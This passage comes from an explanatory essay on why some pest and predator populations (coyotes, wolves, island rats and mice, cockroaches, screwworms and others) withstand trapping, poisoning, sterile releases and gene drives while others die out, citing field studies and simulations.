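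These are anecdotes, and the people who told them had reason to make the wolf sound formidable. They also concern a few late survivors, which were probably warier than the many wolves that hunters had already killed, much like the last possums in a New Zealand forest. The stories make it plausible that some wolves were as trap-wise as any coyote, but they can't show how wary the average wolf was.

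### How large a kill coyotes can replace

In 1975, Guy Connolly and William Longhurst of the University of California published a simulation of how a coyote population responds to killing. Connolly reviewed it 20 years later in the volume edited by Rollins and colleagues. The model starts with 100 coyotes in an area that can support that many breeding animals. Each year the females give birth, people kill a fixed percentage of all the coyotes, pups included, and some of the rest die naturally.

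As coyotes become scarcer, the survivors breed more and are less likely to die of natural causes. The average litter grows from 4.5 pups to nine. The share of adult females that breed rises from 60 to 90 per cent, and the share of females that breed at about one year old rises from zero to 70 per cent. Natural deaths fall from 40 per cent of adults and 61 per cent of pups to 10 per cent of each.

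The simulated coyote population survived indefinitely when 70 per cent of the animals were killed every year, but died out in about 50 years when 75 per cent were killed. When heavy killing stopped, numbers returned to their old level within three to five years. Without any killing, birth control reduced the population significantly only if it stopped 80 to 95 per cent of females from having pups.

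A calculation from the model's inputs explains the limit. Suppose 100 coyotes remain in an area that could hold many more. About 37 of the 50 females breed and produce 336 pups, bringing the total to 436. If people kill 70 per cent and another 10 per cent of the survivors die naturally, 118 are left, more than at the start. If people kill 75 per cent, 98 are left, and the population slowly shrinks.

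The same arithmetic can test how much litter size and age at first breeding matter:

| Breeding when coyotes are scarce | Largest annual kill the population can replace |
|---|---|
| Litters of 9, most females breed at one year | 74% |
| Litters of 6, most females breed at one year | 66% |
| Litters of 9, no females breed until two | 57% |
| Litters of 6, no females breed until two | 50% |

The last row is closest to wolves, which typically have litters of about five or six and rarely breed before they are two. Many wolves first breed even later, so their real limit is probably lower. Early breeding matters more than large litters, because after a heavy kill most of the remaining animals are young.

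The model's exact threshold is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. PEER, an American campaign group for public employees, quotes Connolly and Longhurst's description of their birth and death functions as "largely speculative" in its *Complaint About Information Quality* (2017). Connolly acknowledged in 1995 that researchers had still not measured how strongly coyotes compensate. He would have lowered the model's largest litters from nine to eight, which reduces the limit to about 72 per cent by the arithmetic above.

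Other work suggests that the true limit could be lower. Frederick Knowlton and Eric Gese, in the same volume, consider it unusual for a wild population to grow by more than about 80 per cent in a year, whereas in the Connolly and Longhurst model it can nearly quadruple before any killing. A 1983 simulation by Sterling and colleagues found only that coyote numbers would not be expected to fall if the annual death rate was below 50 per cent. However, the Connolly and Longhurst model left out coyotes arriving from elsewhere, which would make a small area harder to clear than the model predicts.

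PEER objected that the Department of Agriculture had relied on the model for over 40 years to show that coyotes could withstand the department's killing, while ignoring the model creators' conclusion that unselective killing was not a very feasible way to reduce coyotes over large areas. But PEER cited that conclusion in its own support while also calling the model useless, and if the model's numbers are unreliable, they support neither PEER's case nor the department's.

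### Whether killing makes the rest breed more

Opponents of coyote control often argue that it is self-defeating because the survivors breed faster. An open letter on the campaign group Project Coyote's website says that it "cannot be over-emphasized" how powerfully coyotes compensate for losses. Good evidence supports this broad claim, but coyotes can replace their losses in several ways, and larger litters may be the least important.

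Where people leave coyotes alone, the habitat fills with territories and few young join the adult population. In a lightly hunted population in Colorado, all ten adult females examined had been pregnant, but none of the 11 yearlings had. In a nearly unhunted population in Washington State, females first bred at two or three, only 40 per cent of females produced young, and 58 per cent of pups died within 14 weeks. Killing adults opens territories, so more young females can breed and more pups survive.

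Litter size seems to depend more on food. In northern Utah, the average rose and fell with the number of jackrabbits, from fewer than five pups to more than eight. Robert Crabtree, who studied the Washington coyotes, thought that hunting had little effect on litter size and that coyote populations responded to hunting mainly through better survival of young pups.

Newcomers also replace coyotes that people kill, which can be mistaken for faster breeding. Some coyotes live in territorial groups, while others, called transients, wander widely in search of a vacant territory. Transients made up 13 per cent of coyotes on the Texas refuge and 34 per cent of females in another Texas study. One simulation estimated that 35 different coyotes would occasionally use a square mile of southern Texas, although only about three would be there at a time. *Population Dynamics of Eastern Coyotes in Southeastern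 Ontario* (2022) reports that some transients became residents in an area where hunting and trapping were legal all year. Transients there also seemed more likely than residents to be killed.

None of this shows that killing coyotes increases their numbers. In the Connolly and Longhurst model, numbers fall while the killing continues and then recover to their old level, not above it. Some surveys have found more coyotes where people hunt them, but people may hunt where coyotes are already common. The stronger practical objection to killing coyotes is that another pair may soon replace the one a rancher kills, and the new pair may or may not attack sheep.

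### Why wolves disappeared and coyotes spread

Coyotes, like wolves, live in territorial groups. A coyote group usually has two to seven adults, and normally only the dominant female raises pups. But wolves rely on the pack to kill large prey and feed together at carcasses, so a single poisoned carcass could kill several of them. Coyotes more often forage alone, and observers on the Texas refuge saw an average of 1.4 together.

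Diet probably mattered more. Wolves live mainly on large hoofed animals, and settlers had destroyed most of the bison, elk and deer and replaced them with cattle and sheep. Hungry wolves then killed livestock, which brought them into contact with the people trying to exterminate them. Coyotes could live on rabbits, rodents, insects, fruit and carrion. When deer became scarce in Big Bend National Park in Texas, deer remains in coyote droppings fell by about three-quarters, and the coyotes ate more rabbits.

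Wolves also need far more space than coyotes. Coyote territories in southern Texas covered about five to eight square kilometres, while a wolf pack commonly uses a few hundred. A thousand square kilometres might therefore hold well over a hundred coyote litters a year but only a handful of wolf litters. Texas coyotes were unusually dense, so the difference would be smaller elsewhere. Even so, hunters could remove all the wolves from a large area by killing a few dozen.

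The disappearance of wolves helped coyotes. Wolves kill coyotes and compete with them for food, and after wolves returned to Yellowstone in 1995, coyote numbers in parts of the park fell substantially. Most researchers think the loss of large predators and the clearing of forests let coyotes spread east. These changes explain the coyotes' expansion better than their survival, since coyotes had already lived alongside wolves and then withstood decades of poisoning in the West.

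People did clear coyotes from much of the Edwards Plateau, a sheep and goat ranching region in Texas, with years of intensive trapping, poisoning and fencing, but coyotes later returned from the surrounding country. Wolves had fewer places to return from, because the campaign had removed them from most of the land between Canada and Mexico.

Wolves and coyotes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. But the comparison suggests that intelligence and caution are poor predictors of which species will survive. Both animals learn quickly, and nothing suggests that the average wolf was more careless than the average coyote. Caution probably saved many coyotes and made each one harder to kill. It could do the same for a wolf, but a wolf that escaped every trap still needed a mate, large prey and hundreds of square kilometres to raise pups in.

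Wolves recovered only after people stopped trying to exterminate them. Federal protection in the 1970s let them spread from Minnesota and Canada, and the government released others in Yellowstone and Idaho in 1995 and 1996. By 2025 wolves were numerous enough that Wildlife Services killed 324 in a year.

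## Control methods meant to leave survivors nothing to learn

A coyote that escapes from a trap, or a rat that recovers from a weak bait, can avoid the next one, and its young may copy or inherit its caution. Some control methods try to prevent this by killing every animal before any can learn from experience. Others interfere with breeding without causing illness or injury that animals could learn from.

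### Poisoning a whole island at once

The standard way to clear rats from a large island is to drop bait containing brodifacoum from helicopters. This slow-acting anticoagulant can kill after a single feed. The bait lies loose on the ground in every rat's territory, so no rat has to enter a box or trap to reach it.

*The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates from 998 islands. Of the 1,227 attempts that were finished and not followed by reinvasion, 88 per cent succeeded. The rate was also 88 per cent for rats alone (545 of 619), but only 73 per cent for mice (51 of 70). On inhabited islands, it was 82 per cent for all species together. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because people tend to under-report failures. Rats reinvaded islands after another 135 eradications, which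 is a failure of quarantine rather than of the poison.

South Georgia, a British island in the South Atlantic, was the largest success. In *Rodent eradication scaled up*, Martin and Richardson describe how a charity cleared it in stages. Rats can't cross the glaciers that run down to the sea, so each stretch of coast between two glaciers was effectively a separate island. The team treated 128 square kilometres in 2011, waited to see whether the method had worked, then treated the remaining 940 or so in 2013 and 2015.

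The rats collected the pellets eagerly. In the abandoned whaling stations, they took so much bait that whole buildings looked as if workers had forgotten to bait them. The team later found kilograms of pellets rats had stored in drawers and under floors. When workers put out counted piles of fresh pellets some days later, nothing took any. Brodifacoum does not dissolve in water, unlike the 1080 in baits that foxes bury, so the stored pellets were more likely to stay lethal.

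One rat left tracks in the snow near the main base in October 2014, three and a half years after the baiting there. It had probably come from a ship, because two ships had unloaded cargo within days of the sighting and a survivor of the baiting would have been very old. Staff spread more bait and saw no further sign of the rat. The whole operation used over 300 tonnes of bait and cost £10 million, according to BPCA. Searchers with dogs found no rodents, and the charity declared the island clear in May 2018. The poison also killed birds of seven breeding species, although their populations appear to have recovered.

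### The rats that survived on Lord Howe Island

Lord Howe Island, 600 kilometres east of Australia, has about 450 residents, so helicopters could not drop bait everywhere. In 2019 they spread it over 85 per cent of the island. Elsewhere, workers scattered bait by hand and set out about 19,000 bait stations outdoors and thousands more inside buildings. *The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication* (Harper, Pahor and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small proportion of rats apparently avoided the stations, as most ship rats did in the New Zealand tests.

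Nobody found any sign of a rat from October 2019 until April 2021, when a resident reported one in the northern part of the settlement. Over the next four months, the response team accounted for 96 rats and probably failed to find the bodies of another 5 to 15. Frankham (2026), in *Genetic assessment of the introduced rats found on Lord Howe Island*, concluded that the rats were descendants of a few of the island's original rats, not new arrivals from the mainland.

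According to *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project Final Report* (Nixon and Harper, 2025), only two rats may have survived. Even two rats breeding normally should have produced at least 2,800 by April 2021. The survivors may have taken a year to find each other, or been siblings that at first avoided mating. A weak dose of poison might also have damaged their fertility. The first adult female the team found was heavy, and so probably old, but she seemed to have had few young, and two of her four embryos were dead.

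Kill traps caught about one of these rats per 543 trap nights, even though workers had set some traps at known dens. Cameras showed rats sniffing traps and turning away. Three times a trap went off without catching the rat, which probably made that rat warier. The rats mostly avoided the poison pellets until the team added avocado. Every rat known to have encountered the mixture died.

Most of the 96 rats must have been born after the 2019 baiting, so they could not have learned from it themselves. They might have inherited their caution or picked it up from older rats, but Nixon and Harper mainly blame the abundance of other food. The island's plants and insects had been recovering for 18 months, and very few rats were competing for them. The avocado result supports this explanation, since the rats readily ate the same poison in a more attractive food.

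The team finally succeeded by targeting individual rats with poison and traps. Dogs found the dens, cameras recorded which rats were using them, and workers placed bait and traps beside the rats' usual paths. At five dens, they put up a temporary fence and took the den apart, catching eight rats in all as they ran out. The last known rat died in August 2021. After a search of the whole island in 2023, Lord Howe Island Board's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project Summary* (2025) concluded that there were almost certainly no rodents left.

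### Why island eradications fail

Rodents survive an eradication attempt because they cannot get a lethal dose of bait or refuse to eat one. Some may not find enough bait because helicopters left gaps when spreading it or because other animals took it first, as land crabs often do on tropical islands. Young rats still in the nest may also start looking for food only after the bait has gone.

*Factors leading to successful island rodent eradications following initial failure* (Samaniego, Kappes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 35 attempts to eradicate rodents on 17 islands where people had tried more than once. Every failed attempt had operational faults, most often too little bait. Attempts that met modern standards succeeded 58 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the others. However, some successful attempts had similar faults, so finding a fault in a failed attempt does not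 prove that it caused the failure.

People eventually cleared 14 of the 17 islands, 12 of them on the second attempt. Better baiting was enough in most cases, which suggests that many survivors of the first attempt had been lucky. If they had usually passed on strong resistance to the poison or a refusal to eat the bait, the second attempt should have been harder.

In other cases, survivors seem more likely to have refused the bait. On Henderson Island in the South Pacific, a small number of rats survived baiting in 2011. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* found no evidence that the survivors were resistant to brodifacoum, but they may have preferred natural food.

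Mice survived eradication attempts on Gough Island in 2021 and Midway Atoll in 2023, after about 15 years in which nearly every such attempt had worked. *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands* (Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop that looked for the cause. Slugs had eaten bait on Gough, and cockroaches and woodlice-like animals had eaten it on Midway. Mice also nibble their food, and it takes more brodifacoum for their weight to kill them than it does to kill rats.

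The two islands have very different climates and wildlife, but on both, mice had learned to eat seabirds, including live ones. Some mice may have preferred meat to cereal pellets. If so, they survived because of a feeding habit unrelated to poison, much as glucose-averse cockroaches did. The workshop could not identify a single cause, and there was too little monitoring during the operations to settle the question.

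### Trapping whole groups of pigs

Wild pigs often travel in family groups called sounders. A conventional trap closes when a pig touches a trip wire, which may leave the rest of the group outside to see and hear what happened. With newer "smart" traps, a person watches by camera and drops the gate remotely once the whole group is inside. This removes the pigs that might have learned from the capture, but it takes a lot of the trapper's time and requires a mobile phone signal.

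In *Trap evaluation to optimize wild pig removal efforts in remote settings*, Lavelle, Snow and colleagues (2025) compared three simpler traps in a Hawaiian forest with no signal: small metal boxes, larger wire enclosures called corrals, and circular nets about six metres across. Pigs push under the edge of the net to reach the bait and can't easily get out, so others can keep entering after the first. The team prebaited for two weeks and lowered the nets gradually so that pigs got used to them.

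| Trap | Trap nights | Pigs caught | Pigs per capture | Captures of only one pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 225 | 259 | 3.9 | 21% |
| Corral | 162 | 80 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Box | 326 | 96 | 1.6 | 64% |

Nets caught more than twice as many pigs as boxes, both per capture and per hour of work. They were not clearly better than corrals per hour of work. A net capture included every pig that entered between two checks, so it could combine pigs from more than one group.

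The estimated population in the fenced area fell by 82 per cent in about six months, from 485 to 86. The trial did not measure how often a trap caught an entire sounder, or whether pigs that escaped became harder to trap. The traps caught 206 pigs in the first round, 79 in the second and 150 in the third, so survivors did not become steadily harder to catch, although some of the pigs caught in the third round may have been too young to have encountered the earlier traps. The case for catching whole groups rests mainly on what is known about trap shyness in general, and this trial adds little direct evidence for it.

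### Releasing sterile insects

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals such as cattle, deer and, occasionally, people. The American entomologist Edward Knipling proposed controlling it by breeding huge numbers of flies, sterilising them with radiation and releasing them. Female screwworms usually mate only once. A female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch, but she does not fall ill and has no way of learning what went wrong.

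Unlike trapping, releasing sterile males becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer. Suppose an area has a million wild females and a million wild males, and the population would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. People release nine million sterile males every generation, and females mate with whichever male they meet.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females that mate with a fertile male |
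|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 132,000 | 68 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9,500 | 949 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | almost none |

In New Zealand, the last possums took far more effort to trap than the first. Sterile male flies, however, look for the remaining females themselves, and the same release that halved a population of a million flies in one generation would wipe out the last 50 in the next.

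Sterile flies cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao of screwworms in 1954 and Florida by 1959. The United States eliminated its last established populations by 1982, despite a severe outbreak in Texas a decade earlier. In 1976, the biologist Guy Bush and colleagues attributed the outbreak to conditions in the rearing factory, which they argued had favoured flies that competed poorly in the wild. Others blamed the weather and less careful ranching. The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America and reached eastern Panama by 2006. Regular releases there kept out flies from South America for more than 15 years.

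The barrier has since failed. According to the US Department of Agriculture, cases in Panama rose from an average of 25 a year to more than 6,500 in 2023. The fly reached southern Mexico in late 2024, and by September 2025 inspectors had found a case less than 70 miles from the Texas border.

People helped the screwworm spread by moving infested cattle north, often illegally and without inspection. Surveillance had also weakened during the COVID-19 pandemic. A factory in Mexico that once produced about 500 million sterile flies a week had closed after the earlier success, leaving one in Panama that could produce about 100 million a week. These causes are enough to explain the screwworm's return without assuming that wild flies had evolved a defence.

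Another fly, the melon fly, does seem to have evolved a countermeasure. Japan used sterile males against this pest of cucumbers and other crops in the islands of Okinawa Prefecture. Hibino and Iwahashi (1991) reported in *Appearance of wild females unreceptive to sterilized males on Okinawa Is.* that some wild females had begun to reject the factory-bred males.

Females that mated with sterile males left no young, so any inherited tendency to reject those males would have become more common even if no female learned to avoid them. Breeding flies in a factory for many generations can change how males court, which may have helped females tell factory-bred males from wild ones.

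If females in the screwworm calculation became only a tenth as likely to accept a sterile male as a wild one, nine million sterile males would have the effect of 900,000. More than half the females would mate with fertile males, and the population would grow to about 2.6 million instead of halving. To get the original result, people would have to release ten times as many sterile flies or breed males that females found more acceptable. Japan had enough sterile flies to succeed anyway, and eradicated the melon fly from the prefecture by 1993.

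### Gene drives and how animals could resist them

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its young. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that reaches more than half of a carrier's young, so it can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. Some drives occur naturally, such as the *t* haplotype in house mice, which damages sperm that do not carry it.

Many artificial drives use CRISPR, a gene-editing system in which a guide directs a cutting enzyme to a particular DNA sequence. In an animal with one copy of the drive, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome at that sequence. The cell may then repair the cut by copying in the drive from the other chromosome. All the young inherit the drive if this happens in every cell that produces eggs or sperm, and three-quarters do if it happens in half of those cells.

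To reduce a population, researchers can put a gene drive inside a gene that females need to be fertile. Females with one copy of the drive can still breed and pass it on, but those with two are sterile. As the drive spreads, more and more females have no young. Animals can't taste or smell the drive, and it spreads through mating, which the population needs to survive.

At the New Zealand rat workshop in April 2025, researchers presented 20,000 simulations of releasing such rats on a large island. Predator Free 2050 Limited reported that the results suggested eradication was possible in a manageable time. The simulations used rates of gene copying from published experiments, but nobody had yet shown that the proposed drive worked in laboratory rats. According to the workshop's report, the drive would probably not be available in the short or even medium term.

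Progress in mice has been slow too. In *The LAST Mile*, Birand, Hay and colleagues (2026) describe the gene drives tested in mammals so far as inefficient. In simulations, even a relatively fast drive, which adds CRISPR to the *t* haplotype, could take a decade or more to eradicate about 200,000 island mice. A drive could also spread beyond the island, which makes regulators and the public harder to convince.

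Resistance can arise from the drive's own cutting. Instead of copying the drive, a cell sometimes joins the cut ends back together and adds or loses a few DNA letters. The guide may no longer match the altered sequence, in which case the drive can't cut it again. If the gene still works, females with the altered version stay fertile while others become sterile, so natural selection strongly favours the altered version.

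Some animals may have a protective sequence before anyone releases the drive. A population of 200,000 mice has 400,000 copies of a typical gene. If one copy in 10,000 had such a sequence, the population would already have about 40 such copies.

Hammond, Kyrou and colleagues (2017) tested a gene drive that made female malaria mosquitoes infertile in *The creation and selection of mutations resistant to a gene drive over multiple generations*. The drive spread through caged populations at first, then declined as resistant versions of the target gene replaced it. In 2018 the same research group targeted part of a gene called *doublesex* that hardly varies between mosquitoes, probably because most changes to it are harmful. That drive wiped out two caged populations within 11 generations, and no resistant version that kept the gene working took over. Wild populations are far larger, so a rare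 mutation that blocks the drive but keeps the gene working would have many more chances to appear. Using several guide RNAs to target different sites should help, because a chromosome would then need protective changes at every site.

Birand and colleagues propose methods for mice that do not rely on a gene drive. People would first kill more than 90 per cent of the mice with poison, then repeatedly release modified males to find the remaining females. In the version that worked best in their model, called Gravid Lethal, a female that mated with one of these males would die during pregnancy. In simulations with intensive releases and monitoring, this version eradicated a population of 11,000 mice from a 125-hectare island in under 2.3 years. Nobody has yet made such a male. Like the campaign in Okinawa, the method would depend on wild females continuing to accept the released males.

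## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Sterile males and gene drives are meant to work where traps and poisons leave survivors. The table compares the main animals that people have tried to trap or poison. Generation times are hard to measure in the wild, so the table gives the approximate age at which females start to breed instead.

| Animal and method | Route to resistance | Breeds from | Share killed | Do survivors learn from it? | What limits people | Outcome |
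|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway rats, early poisons | Neophobia and bait shyness | 2–3 months | 9–94% (dicoumarol) | Yes, by falling ill | Labour, and the rats' other food | Slower poisons overcame most bait shyness |
| House mice, bromadiolone | Inherited change in one enzyme | 6–8 weeks | 85% of ordinary mice, 9% with the Algerian gene | Very little | Harm to wildlife | Resistance spread, but some stronger poisons still work |
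| German cockroaches, sweet bait | Inherited aversion to glucose | 2–3 months | Over 90% at first, then numbers rose | Very little | Not knowing why the bait failed | New baits worked |
| Rabbits, 1080 | Probably inherited tolerance | 3–4 months | 51–77% | Possibly | Risk to other animals | Baiting works less well |
| House crows, traps and slow poison | Learning, perhaps from one another | About 2 years | Unknown | From traps, probably | Money, import rules, public safety | Returned after near-clearance in Kenya |
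| Possums, traps and 1080 | Temperament and bait shyness | 1–2 years | Over 95% (traps) | Yes, after a weak dose | Cost of the last few | Gone from some islands, not the mainland |
| Coyotes, many methods | Learning and fast breeding | 1–2 years | Unknown | Yes | Cost, law and newcomers | Spread to both coasts |
| Wolves, many methods | Perhaps learning | 2 years or more | Nearly all, over decades | Probably | Little until the 1970s | Gone from most of the lower 48 states |

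The percentages are only a rough guide, because some come from feeding trials and others from months of work in the field.

The clearest inherited defences are in mice and cockroaches, which breed within months of birth. Their survivors learn little from a campaign and don't need to. Coyotes, possums and crows take a year or more to breed, and the defences researchers have found in them are mostly learning or differences in temperament. An inherited defence takes generations to spread, while a coyote can learn to avoid a trap within its lifetime. Norway rats don't fit this pattern, because they breed quickly and also learn well. Neither do some Australian possums, which breed slowly but had thousands of years to evolve great tolerance of 1080.

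### Conditions for holding out

Like Bomford and O'Brien, Byrom and Parkes, in *Applying the seven rules for eradication to pest-free New Zealand*, treat three requirements for eradication as critical: killing animals faster than they breed, keeping newcomers out and putting every animal at risk. A population can survive if people fail to meet even one. The cases suggest six conditions that make survival more likely, though none guarantees it.

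A population persists only if some animals survive every campaign, but very few may be enough. Two rats may have been enough to start repopulating Lord Howe Island. Very small populations sometimes die out without further killing, partly because the survivors can't find mates, but for most pests researchers don't know how small is too small. Surviving one method isn't enough either. Goats on Raoul Island survived repeated culls for 12 years, but hunters eventually killed them all. On Kapiti, another New Zealand island, possums became too scarce for trapping to reduce them further, so people used trained dogs to eliminate the rest.

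Large numbers and fast breeding also help, as they did for cockroaches. Whitehead, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *When evolution is the solution to pollution*, note the irony that species people try to kill with chemicals tend to evolve, while those they want to keep tend to decline. The targets are mostly insects, weeds and microbes with huge populations and short generations. A large population is less likely to die out by chance before a rare protective gene becomes common. Fast breeding helps even without evolution, because it replaces the dead. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* found that mammals with larger litters were generally at lower risk of extinction, although this did not hold among small species.

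Yet people eradicated the muskrats and coypus introduced to Britain, even though both are large rodents that breed rapidly. A campaign against American mink failed, although mink breed more slowly. The ecologist Michael Usher, whom Bomford and O'Brien cite, thought the main difference was that mink travel much further. In Scotland, people eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but campaigns against the widespread muskrats of continental Europe failed.

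Madgwick, Tunstall and Kanitz (2024), in *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides*, modelled how population size, breeding and killing interact when no animal is resistant at the start. In their standard case, a population of ten million can at most double in each generation, and one individual in 100 million acquires a resistance mutation, so a mutation appears about once every ten generations. A pesticide that killed 49 per cent of non-resistant individuals in each generation would eventually reduce the population to about 770,000, and a new mutation would then appear only about once every 130 generations. If the pesticide killed more than half, the survivors could not replace the dead, and the population would die out unless a resistance mutation arose and spread first.

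This helps explain two of the team's results. Extinction goes from impossible to highly likely as killing increases over a narrow range. Heavier killing can also delay resistance, because a smaller population produces fewer mutations. But if resistant individuals already exist, heavy killing gives them an immediate advantage.

Populations withstand poisons more easily if they already contain useful genetic variation, as cockroaches probably did before anyone sold glucose bait. Atlantic killifish, which live in some of the most polluted estuaries in the United States, have repeatedly evolved tolerance to industrial chemicals. Whitehead and colleagues think their exceptional genetic diversity made this possible. But useful variation can also arrive later. *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* concludes that weeds have mostly resisted herbicides with variants they already had, while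 fungi have mostly resisted fungicides through new mutations. Some house mice got their protective variants from another species after people had started using warfarin. Animals can also persist without proven resistance variants. Norway rats surveyed in the northeastern United States had none, yet rats are still plentiful there.

Resistance also spreads more easily when people use one tool for a long time, as with the glucose bait for cockroaches. A pesticide usually acts on one specific target, so one or a few genetic changes can be enough to defeat it. Industrial pollution often contains many chemicals that cause harm in different ways, so resistance is less likely to evolve. People can also learn from repeated campaigns what to change. Landcare Research's *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* notes that managers can record where they caught animals, how much effort it took, and the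 animals' age and sex, then adjust their plans.

Screwworms are an exception because releasing sterile males kept working against them for decades, from Florida to Panama. Coyotes are the opposite exception, having survived traps, several poisons and shooting from aircraft.

Refuges allow animals to return after people have cleared an area. Bomford and O'Brien cite a count of 27 "successful" insect eradications in California, 15 of which targeted the same species, the oriental fruit fly. They also describe a reserve in New South Wales where clearing foxes from 20,400 hectares cost $18,000, and baiting around the edges to keep others out cost about $16,000 a year. Yet a refuge may not help while the killing continues. Wolves survived in Canada and Minnesota but recovered elsewhere only after people stopped trying to exterminate them. Newcomers from a refuge can also dilute a population's resistance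 to poison.

Finally, animals survive more easily when cost, law, harm to other species or lack of interest limits what people do. Kenya's house crows recovered after regulators stopped imports of the poison that had nearly cleared them from some towns. But the mice on Gough Island survived even though people had the money and permission to spread poison from the air.

### Does intelligence predict resistance?

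Among these animals, intelligence seems a better guide to how they resist than to whether their populations survive. Wolves and crows are better at solving problems than cockroaches, yet wolves disappeared from most of the lower 48 states and people in Kenya have poisoned house crows in huge numbers. Cockroaches, meanwhile, made a successful bait useless within a few years. Eight cases are too few to establish this pattern, especially as the animals differ in many other ways.

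Learning helps animals avoid traps and poison, but it can also get them killed. *The cognition of 'nuisance' species* (Barrett, Stanton and Benson-Amram, 2018) reviews research on animals that come into conflict with people. Curiosity, boldness and problem-solving help these animals find food and shelter around humans, but can also make them a nuisance. Kea, which are New Zealand parrots, open cars and rubbish bins, and people have killed them because of the damage. Barrett and colleagues warn that researchers tend to look for advanced abilities in animals that people often encounter, and recommend studying a wider range of species.

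Thriving among people does not necessarily require more intelligence than living in the wild. Johnson-Ulrich and Forss (2025), in *How cognitively demanding is the urban niche?*, describe a test in which spotted hyenas could get meat out of a box in up to four ways. Hyenas from wild habitat were more innovative than those from a city or an area that was becoming urban. Urban and rural grey squirrels, in both their native and introduced ranges, performed about equally well on several tasks. Johnson-Ulrich and Forss suggest that cities may be easier places to live for some species that already learn well. *Behavioral convergence under urbanization*, however, reports that the house mouse subspecies that have lived alongside people longest solved food puzzles better than the others.

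Studies of brain size cover far more species, though brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) analysed 474 mammal species. Those with large brains for their body size tended to have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning, and this slower breeding made them more vulnerable to extinction. The team looked for a separate benefit from a larger brain and found none. In primates, a larger brain was also directly associated with greater risk.

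The fossil record suggests that large brains were once more useful. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that larger-brained mammals were more likely to survive the extinctions that began during the last ice age. According to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Eric Abelson found a similar advantage among most carnivores over the past 40 million years, but the opposite among living mammals. Abelson thinks humans have changed which animals are likely to die out. This can't fully explain the difference, because people were already hunting many of the mammals that died out around the end of the ice age.

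Part of the explanation may be how many animals die each year. *Slowly but Surely* reports that young primates of larger-brained species survive better, but that their populations have a lower maximum growth rate. Better survival outweighs slower growth when few animals die each year, but the growth rate matters more when people kill half the population every year.

There is some evidence that intelligence protects individual animals from hunters, but researchers dispute it. *Brain size and the risk of getting shot* (Møller and Erritzøe, 2016) used records of nearly 4,000 birds brought to a Danish taxidermist, of which hunters had shot about 300. Scientific American reported that the shot birds' brains were about 5 per cent smaller on average, after allowing for differences such as age, sex and body size. But the other birds had died too, some by hitting windows or wires, so the study did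 not compare shot birds with living birds that had escaped hunters. In 2017, Robert Zink and Erica Stuber published a comment that found no relationship between brain size and the risk of being shot, to which Møller and Erritzøe replied.

Killing some animals might also change how capable the remaining ones are. In *Environmental, individual and social traits of free-ranging raccoons influence performance*, Stanton, Bridge and colleagues (2022) gave raccoons in Laramie, Wyoming, a box that released food when they pressed the correct button. Raccoons that had been calmer when handled were more likely to learn to use it. The researchers suggest that killing bold raccoons could leave shyer ones that learn better and are harder to manage. They did not test this, because they released the raccoons they caught.

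### Most of the animals die

Cockroach populations became resistant to glucose bait because most of the individuals died. To see how large such losses can be, suppose a population of 100,000 includes 100 resistant animals, each campaign kills 90 per cent of the others, and the population recovers fully between campaigns. By the time half of the animals are resistant, people will have killed about 261,000 non-resistant ones. The population is then much harder to poison, but the animals that died did not benefit from the change.

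Learning can protect the animal that does it. A rat that recovers from a weak dose of poison may avoid the next bait, although many rats die before they can learn. Learning from others can be even less dangerous. Many of Seattle's crows came to recognise a trapper's mask after researchers caught and released only a few birds.

Individual animals can also remain in danger while their species' population holds steady or grows. Coyotes have spread across most of North America, but Wildlife Services still kills tens of thousands of them a year.

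### The animals that failed to resist

The best-known cases make animals seem to defeat trapping and poisoning more often than they do, because pest controllers study populations that are still causing trouble more than those people have wiped out. On islands, most completed attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates have succeeded. That success rate probably overstates how well eradication works in general, though, since people tend to choose islands they think they can clear.

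The thylacine, a wolf-like marsupial from Tasmania, is a useful comparison because it did not survive. Settlers blamed it for killing sheep, although the National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine* attributes most of the losses to feral dogs and poor management. The Tasmanian government introduced a bounty in 1886 and paid it for 2,184 thylacines before ending it in 1909. People found only a few after that and caught the last known wild one in 1933.

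The bounty kill seems too small to explain the thylacine's extinction on its own. It averaged about 90 animals a year, or 2 to 5 per cent of an estimated original population of 2,000 to 4,000, although the true kill may have been twice as high. Prowse, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *No need for disease*, assumed that a sparse population could grow by about 40 per cent a year. When they modelled thylacines alone, the species usually survived unless they assumed very heavy hunting, a small starting population or slow breeding. Adding a disease outbreak did not change this.

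The researchers then added the thylacine's main prey, kangaroos and wallabies. Settlers hunted these animals and brought in sheep that competed with them for grass. In this version, the thylacine readily died out without disease.

Thylacines lacked most of the conditions that helped other animals hold out. They were never numerous, and they had no refuge because they had disappeared from mainland Australia about 2,000 years earlier. Scientific American mentions a study suggesting that their low genetic diversity would eventually have doomed them even without hunting. People's interest in killing them was limited, since the government stopped paying bounties, but it stopped too late to save them.

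This is consistent with the six conditions, but it covers only one species, and the model used birth rates from Tasmanian devils and death rates from spotted hyenas. The model also left out learning, so it can't show whether thylacines had become wary of traps, though any wariness they had did not save them. Like wolves, they lost much of their prey while people were killing them.

### What people could not do and what they would not do

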